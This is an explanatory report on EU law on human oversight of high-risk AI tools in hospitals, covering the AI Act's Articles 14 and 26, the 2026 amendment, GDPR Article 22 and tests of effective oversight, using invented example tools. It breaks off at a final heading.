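# Human oversight of high-risk AI in hospitals: what the law requires and how to organise a committee to meet it

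## AI tools in hospitals and when European law calls them high-risk

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) in hospitals means the arrangements that let people understand, monitor, override and stop an AI system to prevent harm. In the European Union, the duty to make these arrangements comes mainly from the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and classifies AI systems by risk. The Act bans a few practices and sets its strictest requirements, including human oversight, for the *high-risk AI systems* it permits. Most AI software that helps clinicians diagnose or treat patients is high-risk. Much other hospital software is not, and the classification of some common tools depends on what the maker wrote in the instructions for use.

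### Three tools

Some chest X-ray tools prioritise images for radiologists, who would otherwise read them in roughly the order they arrive. The software scores each new image for urgent findings, such as a collapsed lung, and moves any image that scores above a set threshold to the front of the queue. A radiologist still reads every image, so the software changes only when each one is read.

A sepsis tool monitors patients rather than sorting a queue of cases. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment matters. The software takes vital signs and laboratory results from the electronic patient record, updates a risk score as new values come in, and alerts a nurse or doctor when the score crosses a threshold. If the tool misses a patient, no alert appears, so clinicians have no result to question.

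A note-drafting tool records the conversation between doctor and patient, transcribes it, and uses a language model to draft a letter or record entry. The doctor corrects the draft and signs it. Typical errors are adding details that nobody mentioned and leaving out things that were said.

Writers on AI policy usually describe human oversight with three labels set out in the 2019 ethics guidelines of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. A human *in the loop* can intervene in every decision. A human *on the loop* watches the system as it runs and steps in when something goes wrong. A human *in command* decides whether and when to use the system at all, with its wider effects in mind. These labels are useful but imprecise, because a doctor who signs a drafted note without reading it is still formally in the loop. Two narrower terms are more useful to a hospital. *Output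 review* means that a person checks each AI result before anyone acts on it. *System supervision* means that people track how a tool performs over many patients and change, restrict or stop its use.

### The example hospital

The *example hospital* is an invented public hospital in the EU. It takes 40,000 chest X-rays a year, of which 800 (2%) show an urgent finding. Its X-ray tool has a *sensitivity* of 92%, meaning that it flags 92% of urgent images, and a *specificity* of 90%, meaning that it correctly leaves 90% of non-urgent images unflagged. None of these figures comes from a real product.

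The tool therefore flags 736 of the 800 urgent images (0.92 × 800) and misses 64. It also wrongly flags a tenth of the 39,200 non-urgent images, or 3,920.

| | Urgent finding | No urgent finding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 736 | 3,920 | 4,656 |
| Not flagged | 64 | 35,280 | 35,344 |
| Total | 800 | 39,200 | 40,000 |

Only 736 of the 4,656 flagged images (about 16%) are urgent, even though both percentages sound high. The radiologists see about 13 flags a day, most of them false alarms. The tool also misses slightly more than one urgent image a week. Those images stay in the ordinary queue until a radiologist reaches them, so the direct harm is delay. The harm could be greater if staff came to assume that unflagged images are safe.

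Overall accuracy would be a poor guide here. The tool classifies 90% of the images correctly, but software that never flagged anything would classify 98% correctly and miss all 800 urgent images.

### Medical devices, notified bodies, providers and deployers

The AI Act bases much of its classification of hospital AI on older law on medical products. Under the Medical Devices Regulation, (EU) 2017/745, a *medical device* is any instrument, software or other article that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose in human beings, such as diagnosing, predicting, monitoring or treating disease. A companion regulation, (EU) 2017/746, covers tests on samples such as blood or tissue. The purpose that counts is the one the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions and in the sales material.

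Devices fall into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from low risk to high. Software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment starts in class IIa and moves up as the possible harm from a wrong decision grows. From class IIa upwards, a *notified body*, an independent organisation designated by a national authority, must assess a device before it goes on sale. Manufacturers of most class I devices certify their own products. The Norwegian company DNV is a notified body, and the trade news site Medical Device Network has reported its views on the overlap between the two laws.

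The AI Act adds two roles. The *provider* is the company or body that develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. For the chest X-ray tool, the software company is the provider and the example hospital is the deployer. The radiologists are neither, since they work under the hospital's authority. A company based outside the Union that sells its tool there has the same duties as a European provider, according to the scope article in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's marked-up text of the Act.

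### Classifying a tool step by step

Software can be high-risk under European AI law only if it is an AI system. The legal definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces on its *Article 6* page, covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. A model trained on thousands of past admissions to predict sepsis meets this definition. A warning chart that adds up points for pulse, temperature and blood pressure under a rule written by clinicians probably does not, even when a computer does the adding.

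An AI system can be classed as high-risk under Article 6 of the Act in two ways. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* sets out the consolidated text as of 27 July 2026.

Under the first route, Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by one of the product-safety laws in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of such a product. Those laws include both medical device regulations. The relevant law must also require a third party to assess the product before it is sold. The chest X-ray tool and the sepsis tool meet both conditions because each is a device in its own right and its class requires assessment by a notified body. The law firm Taylor Wessing concludes that the vast majority of AI-enabled devices are high-risk under this route.

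Under the second route, Article 6(2), a system is high-risk because of its use, whether or not device law covers it. Annex III lists these uses. The important entry for patient care is "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", meaning software that helps decide which emergency patients come first. A provider can sometimes exempt a listed system by showing that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that assessment and register the system. Systems that profile people cannot be exempted, and since European data protection law counts the automated evaluation of a person's health as profiling, triage software will seldom qualify. Annex III also covers some hospital software unrelated to patients. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a public guide to the law, gives the example of software that sorts CVs for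 recruitment.

A tool can fall under both routes. Suppose the example hospital's X-ray tool served the emergency department and its ranking in effect decided which patient a doctor saw next. It would be a device and arguably a triage system too. Since the 2026 amendment, the Act has required the provider in such a case to follow the assessment procedure in device law. It is still unclear which of two starting dates applies, so a cautious hospital would plan for the earlier one.

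The same amendment narrowed the term "safety component". AI that serves only user assistance, convenience, efficiency or similar purposes no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. This helps the makers of scanners with small built-in AI features. It does not affect the X-ray tool, because that software is itself the device and its classification never depended on being a safety component.

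### Hospital-built tools, drafted notes and class I devices

Some hospitals have the data and staff to build their own sepsis model. Article 5(5) of the Medical Devices Regulation lets a hospital make a device and use it on its own patients without a notified body, under certain conditions. The hospital must run a quality management system, justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs, and not transfer the device to another legal entity. If no notified body is needed, the model appears not to meet the second condition of Article 6(1) of the AI Act, so it would not be high-risk by that route.

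The literal reading of Article 6(1) looks stronger, because the condition concerns what the law requires of the product in question. But the same model carries the same risk whoever built it, so one could instead read the condition as being whether this type of product normally needs outside assessment. No court has yet enforced the rule, which does not apply until 2028. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification repeat the two conditions in general terms, according to datalawgy's summary, *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

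A hospital loses the exemption if it gives its model to another hospital that is a separate legal entity, because this breaches a condition of Article 5(5). The ordinary device rules then apply, including assessment by a notified body. The exemption also has no effect on Annex III, so a hospital that builds its own emergency triage software is both the provider and the deployer of a high-risk AI system and has the duties of both.

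Most note-drafting tools are not classed as high-risk. Turning a conversation into a letter is an administrative purpose, so the software is not a medical device, and Annex III has no entry for clinical documentation. Errors in these drafts can still injure people, for example if a draft omits a penicillin allergy and the doctor signs it unread. But classification under Article 6 depends on a system's purpose and the regulatory procedure that applies to it, not on how much harm a single mistake could do.

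If the maker adds a function that proposes a diagnosis, the tool supplies information for a clinical decision. It then falls under the device rules, in at least class IIa, and is therefore high-risk. Sellers can add such a function in a routine software update, and a hospital that classified the tool only once, at purchase, may not notice. Software that summarises records is harder to classify. When it condenses a long record for a doctor who is about to choose a treatment, it also determines what the doctor will not see. Whether that counts as clerical work or decision support depends a good deal on how the maker describes the software.

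A hospital can also make an AI system high-risk by giving it a new purpose. If managers told staff to use a general-purpose chatbot to rank patients in the emergency department, the hospital would become the system's provider under Article 25. Since the 2026 amendment, the original supplier must then give the hospital documentation, technical access and information about known failure modes. The supplier is exempt if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, which suppliers have good reason to do.

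Devices in class I, the lowest risk class, usually need no notified body and so fall outside Article 6(1). Few AI tools belong in this class, because software that informs diagnosis or treatment starts in class IIa. However, the directive that preceded the current regulation let manufacturers place much more software in class I. The European Commission's proposal to revise the device regulations notes that the transitional period for older devices ends on 31 December 2027 or 31 December 2028, depending on risk class. A hospital may therefore own a tool labelled class I whose maker will soon need a notified body to keep selling it, so the label is not a safe basis for a decision that has to last several years.

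### The 2026 amendment and its dates

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 to AI in medical devices and other regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates and has been in force since 27 July 2026. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk under Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk under Article 6(1) and Annex I, such as the example hospital's X-ray tool.

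The legislators said this was because technical standards and national authorities were late. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on when it decided the standards were ready. Parliament and the Council of the EU, where the national governments sit, both rejected that mechanism in favour of fixed dates, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the law firm Cuatrecasas' account of where each change came from.

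The delay covers all the rules that matter for oversight: the high-risk classification, the requirement in Article 14 that high-risk systems allow effective human oversight, and the duties of deployers in Article 26. So in December 2026, no hospital is in breach of the AI Act for lack of human oversight.

For many tools the wait will be longer. Under Article 111, if a high-risk system was on the market before its starting date, the Act applies to its operators only once the design changes significantly. The amendment widened this exemption by counting from the date the first unit of that type and model went on sale. If a company sells its X-ray tool to one clinic in 2027, another hospital can buy the same version in 2029 and the exemption still applies.

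How long software stays exempt depends on what counts as a "significant" change. Recital 177 of the Act equates the term in substance with "substantial modification", which is roughly a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. Retraining the model on new images might qualify, but correcting a spelling in a menu clearly would not.

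Providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 at the latest to meet the Act's requirements, however old the system is. It would be sensible for the example hospital to assume that this deadline covers its X-ray tool, even if the tool's design never changes. A publicly owned hospital could argue that it is not a "public authority", since the Act does not define the term and elsewhere uses the wider phrase "bodies governed by public law", but relying on that argument would be risky. A private clinic with identical software would have no final deadline.

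### The dispute over medical devices in Annex I

Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections, and the section determines whether hospitals have any direct oversight duty for most of their AI. Medical devices are in Section A, so the Act applies to them in full alongside the product law. Almost none of the Act applies directly to products in Section B, and legislators are to add matching requirements to the laws for those products later.

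During the negotiations on the amendment, Parliament proposed moving every law in Section A to Section B. The device industry supported this. *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, from the manufacturers' trade association MedTech Europe, gives the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. The software's maker must already prove clinical validity and monitor safety under device law, and the association argues that a second procedure for the AI part would add no meaningful check for patients. Campaigners opposed the proposal. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) argues that AI devices would keep the high-risk label but lose any meaningful high-risk obligations.

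The industry's argument has some merit for assessing products before sale, since one notified body can check both sets of requirements together. It has little bearing on hospitals. Device law applies mainly to manufacturers and has no close equivalent to the deployer's duties, which can be kept even if the manufacturers' duplicate procedure is removed. The campaigners overstate the loss if the matching requirements do arrive, but there would have been a gap until then.

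In a negotiating note of April 2026, the presidency of the Council of the EU (2026) recorded no support among the governments for so radical a move. It warned that the change would largely exempt whole sectors, including medical devices, from the high-risk rules for the foreseeable future. The compromise of 7 May moved only machinery to Section B. Parliament gave its final approval in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026).

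A separate bill, the Commission's December 2025 proposal to revise the two medical device regulations, could still place devices in Section B. That idea was still under negotiation a month after the May compromise, although an update to the law firm Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* treated it as finished once the compromise was reached. The Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report of 5 June, records that several governments support limiting how far the AI Act applies to medical devices, though some want to add to the powers for setting AI requirements in device law.

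Parliament's public health committee has since adopted its position on the revision, according to *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* in the German pharmacists' journal Pharmazeutische Zeitung. The committee's text largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs. The full Parliament was aiming to vote in early 2027. In its *Reaction to the provisional agreement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), MedTech Europe makes clear that the industry will keep pressing for device-only rules in talks on the revision.

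The treatment of machinery suggests what moving medical devices would mean for hospitals. The Commission must now write the AI Act's design requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, into machinery law, along with some duties of providers. It does not have to add Article 26, which contains the hospital's duty to oversee the tools it uses. If devices were treated the same way, makers would still have to build tools that people can oversee, but hospitals would lose their AI Act duty to oversee them unless legislators restated that duty in another law.

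A milder change, already law, requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where AI Act requirements may give way to device law that protects patients at least as well. This power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so it can affect the design requirements in Article 14 but not the deployer's duties in Article 26. For now, a hospital has good reason to prepare for August 2028 assuming those duties will apply, and to follow the device law revision in case they do not.

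### What already binds hospitals

The postponement does not change earlier obligations, as the law firm Steptoe notes in its summary of the amendment. Device law already applies, so the X-ray tool needs its certificate, its manufacturer must monitor it after sale, and a hospital that builds its own device must meet the conditions of Article 5(5). National rules add duties for organisations that operate devices.

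The General Data Protection Regulation, (EU) 2016/679, also applies and gives health data special protection. It requires an impact assessment before large-scale processing of such data, and it restricts decisions made without human involvement that seriously affect a person. The 2026 amendment allows but does not require deployers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, in exceptional cases where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards.

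Providers of note-drafting tools, like providers of other systems that generate synthetic text, must make the output detectable as machine-made. Those with products on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The Act exempts software that only assists with standard editing, but a tool that writes a whole letter from a recording would probably not qualify.

The AI Act so far imposes only one general duty on hospitals, which is to attend to their staff's *AI literacy*, the skills and understanding that people need to use AI sensibly. Article 4 has applied since February 2025 to providers and deployers of any AI system, high-risk or not, so it covers all three kinds of tool. The original text required a sufficient level of AI literacy. The Commission wanted to drop the obligation, but Parliament resisted. Under the version now in force, organisations must take measures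 that support the development of AI literacy, taking into account people's training, the setting and the patients concerned, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. At the example hospital, a reasonable measure would be to teach the radiologists that about five in six flags are false alarms and that the tool leaves 64 urgent images a year in the ordinary queue.

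## Reading the European duty of human oversight

From August 2028, two articles of the AI Act will require human oversight of the example hospital's X-ray tool. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26 requires deployers to appoint those people, follow the instructions for use and monitor the system. The Act defines neither "human oversight" nor "effective", so the two articles could require anything from a check of every result to periodic monitoring of the tool as a whole.

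### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the consolidated wording as of 27 July 2026. Under paragraph 1, a provider must design a high-risk system, including its screens and controls, so that "natural persons" can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Testing before launch therefore cannot replace oversight in operation. A natural person is a human being, not a legal person such as a company or a hospital. A supervisor with no influence over the system would hardly satisfy the word "effectively".

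Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other design requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. This covers reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. For the X-ray tool, the main remaining risk is that it fails to flag 64 urgent images a year. A foreseeable misuse would be staff leaving unflagged images unread over a weekend because they assume they are safe.

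Paragraph 3 requires measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build them into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In each case, the hospital starts with measures the provider chose. In *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, a legal analysis of the provisional text of early 2024, Griesel and Matschak (2025) warn that a poor choice by the provider directly restricts what the deployer can oversee. The provider must consider what knowledge and training it can expect of deployers, but Griesel and Matschak think this obligation is easy to meet because it involves no duty to investigate.

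Paragraph 4 contains most of the practical detail. It concerns the *overseers*, the people the hospital has named to oversee a particular system. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables the overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

The duty includes enabling overseers to properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and to monitor its operation for anomalies. The Commission originally proposed requiring full understanding, which is hardly feasible for partly autonomous systems. An overseer of the X-ray tool need not know how the model weighs pixels. They should know that it misses 8% of urgent images and flags about 13 images a day, so that they ask questions if it starts flagging 30 a day after the hospital replaces an X-ray machine.

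Overseers must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The wording requires only awareness of the bias, not resistance to it, so a provider could arguably comply with clear warnings in the manual and on the screen. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, note that the bias is especially likely with reliable systems, because people have good reason to turn their attention elsewhere. They also find it odd that the Act singles out one psychological problem when others, such as exhaustion and hindsight bias, matter too.

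The next ability is to interpret the output correctly. A flag from the X-ray tool means roughly a one-in-six chance of an urgent finding, so a radiologist who treats it as a near-certain diagnosis has misread it. The Act does not prescribe a method of explanation, but Griesel and Matschak doubt that an explanation only a machine can read would be enough.

Overseers must be able to *override* the system, that is, to disregard or reverse an output. They must also be free not to use the system at all "in any particular situation". At the example hospital, a radiologist might move an unflagged image to the front of the queue because a ward doctor has phoned about the patient.

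Finally, overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". This is simple for the X-ray tool, because the queue can go back to the order of arrival. It is harder for software that monitors vital signs during surgery, and Griesel and Matschak warn that switching it off could be fatal. Parliament proposed an exception for cases where human interference would increase the risk, but the final text omits it. The words "safe state" may still achieve much of the same result, since a halt that endangers the patient would not meet that requirement.

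Paragraph 5 covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. No clinical tool discussed so far falls under this rule, but the rule matters for interpreting the rest of the article.

### What Article 26 leaves to the hospital

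Article 14 is a design requirement that binds the provider. Griesel and Matschak recount that Parliament wanted deployers to implement oversight "in accordance with" Article 14 too, but the negotiators rejected this. The hospital's own duties are therefore in Article 26, which the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out in full.

Paragraph 1 requires the hospital to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that staff use the system according to its instructions. Under paragraph 2, the hospital must assign oversight to individuals with the right skills, training and authority, and give them "the necessary support". The Act does not define this support, but a sensible interpretation would include protected time, access to performance data and a technical contact.

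Paragraph 3 preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities for the stated purpose of implementing the oversight measures that the provider has indicated. A hospital may decide which radiologist does a check, and when, but it cannot use paragraph 3 to drop the check.

Under paragraph 4, to the extent that the hospital controls the input data, it must ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. If the instructions for the X-ray tool cover adults only, the hospital should not use it on children's images.

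Under paragraph 5, the hospital must monitor the system according to the instructions and, where relevant, inform the provider. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and promptly inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. After a serious incident, it must immediately notify the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Someone at the hospital therefore needs the power to suspend the whole tool, not only to disagree with one result.

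| Task | What the provider must build or supply | What the hospital must organise |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor | Performance figures, known limits, a usable display | Training, time, and people who follow the figures |
| Resist automation bias | A design and information that keep overseers aware of it | Working conditions that leave room for scrutiny |
| Interpret | Output that a clinician can read correctly | Staff with enough expertise in the clinical task |
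| Override | A way to discard or reverse a result | Authority to do so without asking permission |
| Stop | A halt that leaves patients safe | A named person who may use it, and a fallback procedure |

Griesel and Matschak observe that the Act does not settle how many qualified people a hospital needs as a deployer, or whether it may assign oversight to third parties, such as an outside radiology service. They question whether such a flexible rule is suitable for high-risk systems.

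### Three readings of the duty

Under the strictest reading, human oversight means that a person reviews every output. The wording offers some support for this, since overseers must be able to interpret the output and reject it in any particular situation, which is difficult if nobody sees it. Similarly, the non-binding guide to Article 14 from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), usually recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system, even when the volume is high. The agency is reluctant to rely on checks after the event because harm to fundamental rights can be hard to reverse.

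The textual case against compulsory output review is stronger. A 2020 Commission White Paper had listed prior human validation among the possible forms of oversight, and Griesel and Matschak point out that the legislative proposals did not adopt it as a requirement. The legislators did require a check before action for biometric identification, in Article 14(5). That paragraph expressly forbids acting on an unconfirmed match, a ban the Act does not contain for other systems, so it does more than raise the number of checkers from one to two. Article 14(3) also links oversight measures to the system's level of autonomy, which would make little sense if every system had to wait for a person. Output review also does not help the patients whom the sepsis tool misses.

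On a less demanding reading, overseers need not look at every result, but they must have a real power to refuse, reverse or stop the system when they see reason to. This closely fits the override and stop provisions, the word "authority" in Article 26(2), and the wording of Article 14(4), under which providers must *enable* people to act. The weakness of this reading is that overseers could hold the power formally and never use it. Article 14(2) makes the prevention of harm the aim, and overseers cannot use a stop button to prevent harm they have no means of noticing.

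The remaining reading is that human oversight means system supervision. Article 14(4)(a) supports this by including monitoring for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", some of which appear only across many cases. No single X-ray would reveal that the tool's sensitivity had fallen from 92% to 80%. Reviewing cases one at a time would also miss that a tool works less well for women than for men, even though Article 14(2) expressly covers fundamental rights.

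The Act seems to treat performance monitoring as part of human oversight, because Article 14(4)(a) includes monitoring among the overseer's own abilities. Article 26, however, separates the two tasks. Paragraph 2 has the deployer assign oversight to people, while paragraph 5 makes the deployer, as an organisation, responsible for monitoring. Sterz and colleagues also exclude performance monitoring from their working definition of oversight and treat it as an additional responsibility that an overseer may have. Two of them, Kevin Baum and Markus Langer, later co-wrote *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which takes a broader view. It distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of aggregate performance, and compliance oversight of legal and contractual duties. The choice of definition makes little practical difference to a hospital, since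 Article 26(5) requires monitoring in either case.

The readings are compatible. Together, the two articles seem to require both people with real power to intervene and some supervision of the system over time for every high-risk tool. People must also review the tool's outputs when the provider's instructions require it, and this review may also be necessary when weaker oversight would not be commensurate with the risk.

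### A prostate MRI tool that clears scans

The readings lead to different results when a tool acts without a clinician. For example, software might examine magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of the prostate for cancer, clear those it scores as very low risk without a radiologist reading them, and send the rest to a radiologist as usual. Unlike the X-ray tool, which affects only when a radiologist reads an image, this tool decides whether one reads it at all.

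If Article 14 required output review, the clearing function would be unlawful, however accurate the software was. Under the power-to-intervene reading, the tool could be lawful if the hospital had the right safeguards. Staff would need a way to exclude some patients, such as men with a strong family history of prostate cancer. The doctor who ordered the scan would need to know that no radiologist had read it and be able to request a reading. Without that notice, the doctor might mistake the result for a radiologist's opinion and would have no reason to override it.

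System supervision would allow the tool if the hospital could detect missed cancers, which is difficult. Suppose, for illustration, that the software clears 300 scans a year and that three of them show a cancer needing treatment. If a radiologist rereads a random tenth of the cleared scans, the chance of including at least one of those three is only about 27%. The hospital would do better to also check cleared patients' records for later biopsies and cancer diagnoses. This would cover all 300 men, but it may take years to reveal a missed cancer.

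On balance, Article 14 does not appear to prohibit such a tool. But its requirement of commensurate measures means the provider and the hospital need stronger safeguards than for the X-ray queue, because the software has more autonomy and its errors may stay hidden for longer. AESIA's recommendation points towards having a radiologist read every scan, though it is not binding.

The instructions for use may determine whether a radiologist must read every scan. If they require it, a hospital that lets the software clear some scans without a radiologist breaches Article 26(1), whichever reading of Article 14 is correct. Adding a radiologist would not take the tool out of the high-risk class. According to the blog p4sc4l, the Commission's draft guidelines on classification say clearly that human involvement does not by itself change a system's classification.

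### Human intervention under data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may also apply to the MRI tool. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Telling a man that his scan needs no further attention could well count as such a decision.

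There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Decisions based on health data also require either explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest, along with suitable safeguards. A hospital that wanted the software to clear scans would therefore need a legal basis for this, even if it complied with the AI Act.

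"Human intervention" under Article 22 and "human oversight" under the AI Act overlap but differ in scope. Intervention is a safeguard for one person against one decision, usually at that person's request, whereas oversight must exist for as long as a high-risk system is in use, even if no patient complains. Oversight also covers systems that only advise a clinician, to which Article 22 often does not apply. The X-ray tool probably falls outside Article 22 because a radiologist reads every image, although giving a patient with a collapsed lung a low place in the queue is arguably a significant decision in itself.

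A decision can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR if a person merely approves the software's output. European data protection authorities have long held that human involvement must be meaningful and come from somebody with the authority and competence to change the decision. The Court of Justice of the EU went further in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment on credit scoring, holding that producing a score can itself be an automated decision when a third party draws strongly on it. It is unsettled how far this applies to a score that a hospital produces and uses internally. But a hospital would struggle to show meaningful human involvement if its urologist discharged every patient the software cleared without looking further.

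Some lawyers apply this standard to the AI Act. Griesel and Matschak cite Mazzini and Scalzo, who compare the override provision with Article 22 and conclude that oversight must be more than token. The comparison is persuasive because Article 14(1) already requires people to be able to oversee the system "effectively".

### When oversight is effective

Sterz and colleagues offer the most developed test of whether human oversight is effective. They combine psychology, law, philosophy and computer science, and start from the premise that oversight exists to reduce risk. In their account, an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

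The person overseeing the system needs *causal power*, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. Malfunctioning stop buttons and overrides that colleagues routinely ignore are only "pseudo-options". The person also needs *epistemic access*, which means knowing enough about the situation to see the risk and what to do about it. *Self-control* is the ability to decide on an action and follow it through. Severe lack of sleep or hours of monotonous watching can prevent this. Finally, the person needs *fitting intentions*, which means wanting to reduce the risk and giving suitable weight to other interests.

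A radiologist working alone at night at the example hospital can reorder the queue and reject any flag, so she has causal power over single images, but she probably cannot change the tool's threshold. Because she sees one image at a time, she cannot tell whether the tool's sensitivity has fallen since last month. Ten hours into the shift, her self-control may be weak. Her intentions are presumably good, but if managers judge her on how quickly she clears the queue, she has a reason not to look for problems. She may therefore oversee individual results effectively but not the tool itself.

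Sterz and colleagues match their conditions to the Act. The override and stop provisions correspond to causal power and self-control, and the provisions on understanding and interpretation correspond to epistemic access. Fitting intentions have little direct equivalent because the law regulates conduct rather than motives. The comparison also shows that Article 14(4) requires overseers to understand a system's output but does not mention its input, although a badly positioned patient or the wrong type of scan can make a good model fail.

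The test is useful for hospitals mainly because it draws attention to working conditions, such as role conflict, where the same person must use the system to reach a target and also guard against its risks. Accountability may make people more careful, but an overseer who has to file a report after each override may let a doubtful result stand to avoid the paperwork. Clinicians who form their own opinion before seeing the AI result may judge it better, though people tend to dislike systems that force them to do this.

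Sterz and colleagues do not say how much of each condition is enough. They require "sufficient" knowledge and "fitting" intentions, and defend this vagueness by arguing that different settings need different levels. Their position is reasonable as philosophy, but it gives an inspector little to measure. Gaube and colleagues instead assess effectiveness by how far oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. This standard is closer to the purpose in Article 14(2), but it is harder to apply in a single hospital, where serious harms may be too rare to show whether oversight reduces them.

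*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways of checking compliance. The first is a checklist, which an auditor can use to ask whether the overseer has received training and a warning about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. A checklist takes few resources, but a hospital could pass even if its overseers never notice an error. The second is an empirical test, in which overseers work with the system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect and correct wrong outputs. Such tests measure how well oversight works, but they need specialist staff, their results may not apply to another department, and they may need repeating after a software update.

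They suggest combining the two, for instance by running an empirical test when a checklist gives no clear result. AESIA describes an intermediate option, a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs so the deployer can see who catches them. Its guide limits this mode to test environments because planted errors in live use could cause real ones. For the X-ray tool, the hospital could show radiologists old images with some false flags and some flags missing, then compare their responses with the known answers.

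There is also no agreed standard for judging whether oversight is effective. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could justify whatever it did as the best possible option. This would favour hospitals in the short term, but after an injury a court might apply a stricter standard of effectiveness that nobody had spelled out beforehand.

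### The draft standard and official guidance

Technical standards are supposed to supply much of the missing detail. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing them at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard as *harmonised*, a system that conforms to it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Courts would still make the final decision on whether oversight was effective.

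Human oversight now has its own draft standard, prEN 18229-3. The German standards body DIN published it on 7 August 2026 and opened it for comment until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Many documents still refer to the oversight standard as EN 18229-1, which is out of date. An earlier project description from the Serbian standards institute ISS has Part 1 covering logging, transparency and human oversight together, but the draft of May 2026, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is titled only "Logging".

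The draft contains terms, requirements and guidance for all sectors. DIN describes it as primarily intended for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It is therefore aimed more at the maker of the X-ray tool than at the hospital, although a hospital that builds its own high-risk system would also be an intended reader. The presumption of conformity covers the design requirements, including Article 14, but not the deployer's duties in Article 26. A hospital could therefore buy a tool that fully met the standard and still breach Article 26 by giving its overseers no time to do the work.

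The standard's completion date is uncertain. The European Parliament's research service reported in October 2026 that CEN and CENELEC had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI had appeared, on quality management. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to let some delayed AI standards skip the formal vote if the public comment stage ends positively, and to deal with the comments in the next version. If they do this with the oversight draft, a hospital's objection from autumn 2026 might not affect the text until the second edition.

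The Commission's guidance does not yet explain the duty of human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation in May, cover only whether a system is high-risk. The Commission promises separate guidelines on the requirements for such systems and the obligations of providers and deployers. Neither set will be legally binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

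AESIA's guide is therefore the most detailed official advice among these documents, though it is only introductory. The agency last revised it on 10 December 2025 and planned to update it after the Digital Omnibus. The agency asks deployers to document how much autonomy a system has and how staff supervise it, and to assess whether training has worked. The guide's medical example is an insulin pump whose software proposes doses. A doctor must validate or adjust each dose before the patient takes it, while technical staff keep the system running. Everyone should pay particular attention when the software or its data is updated.

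### Whether the text demands a committee

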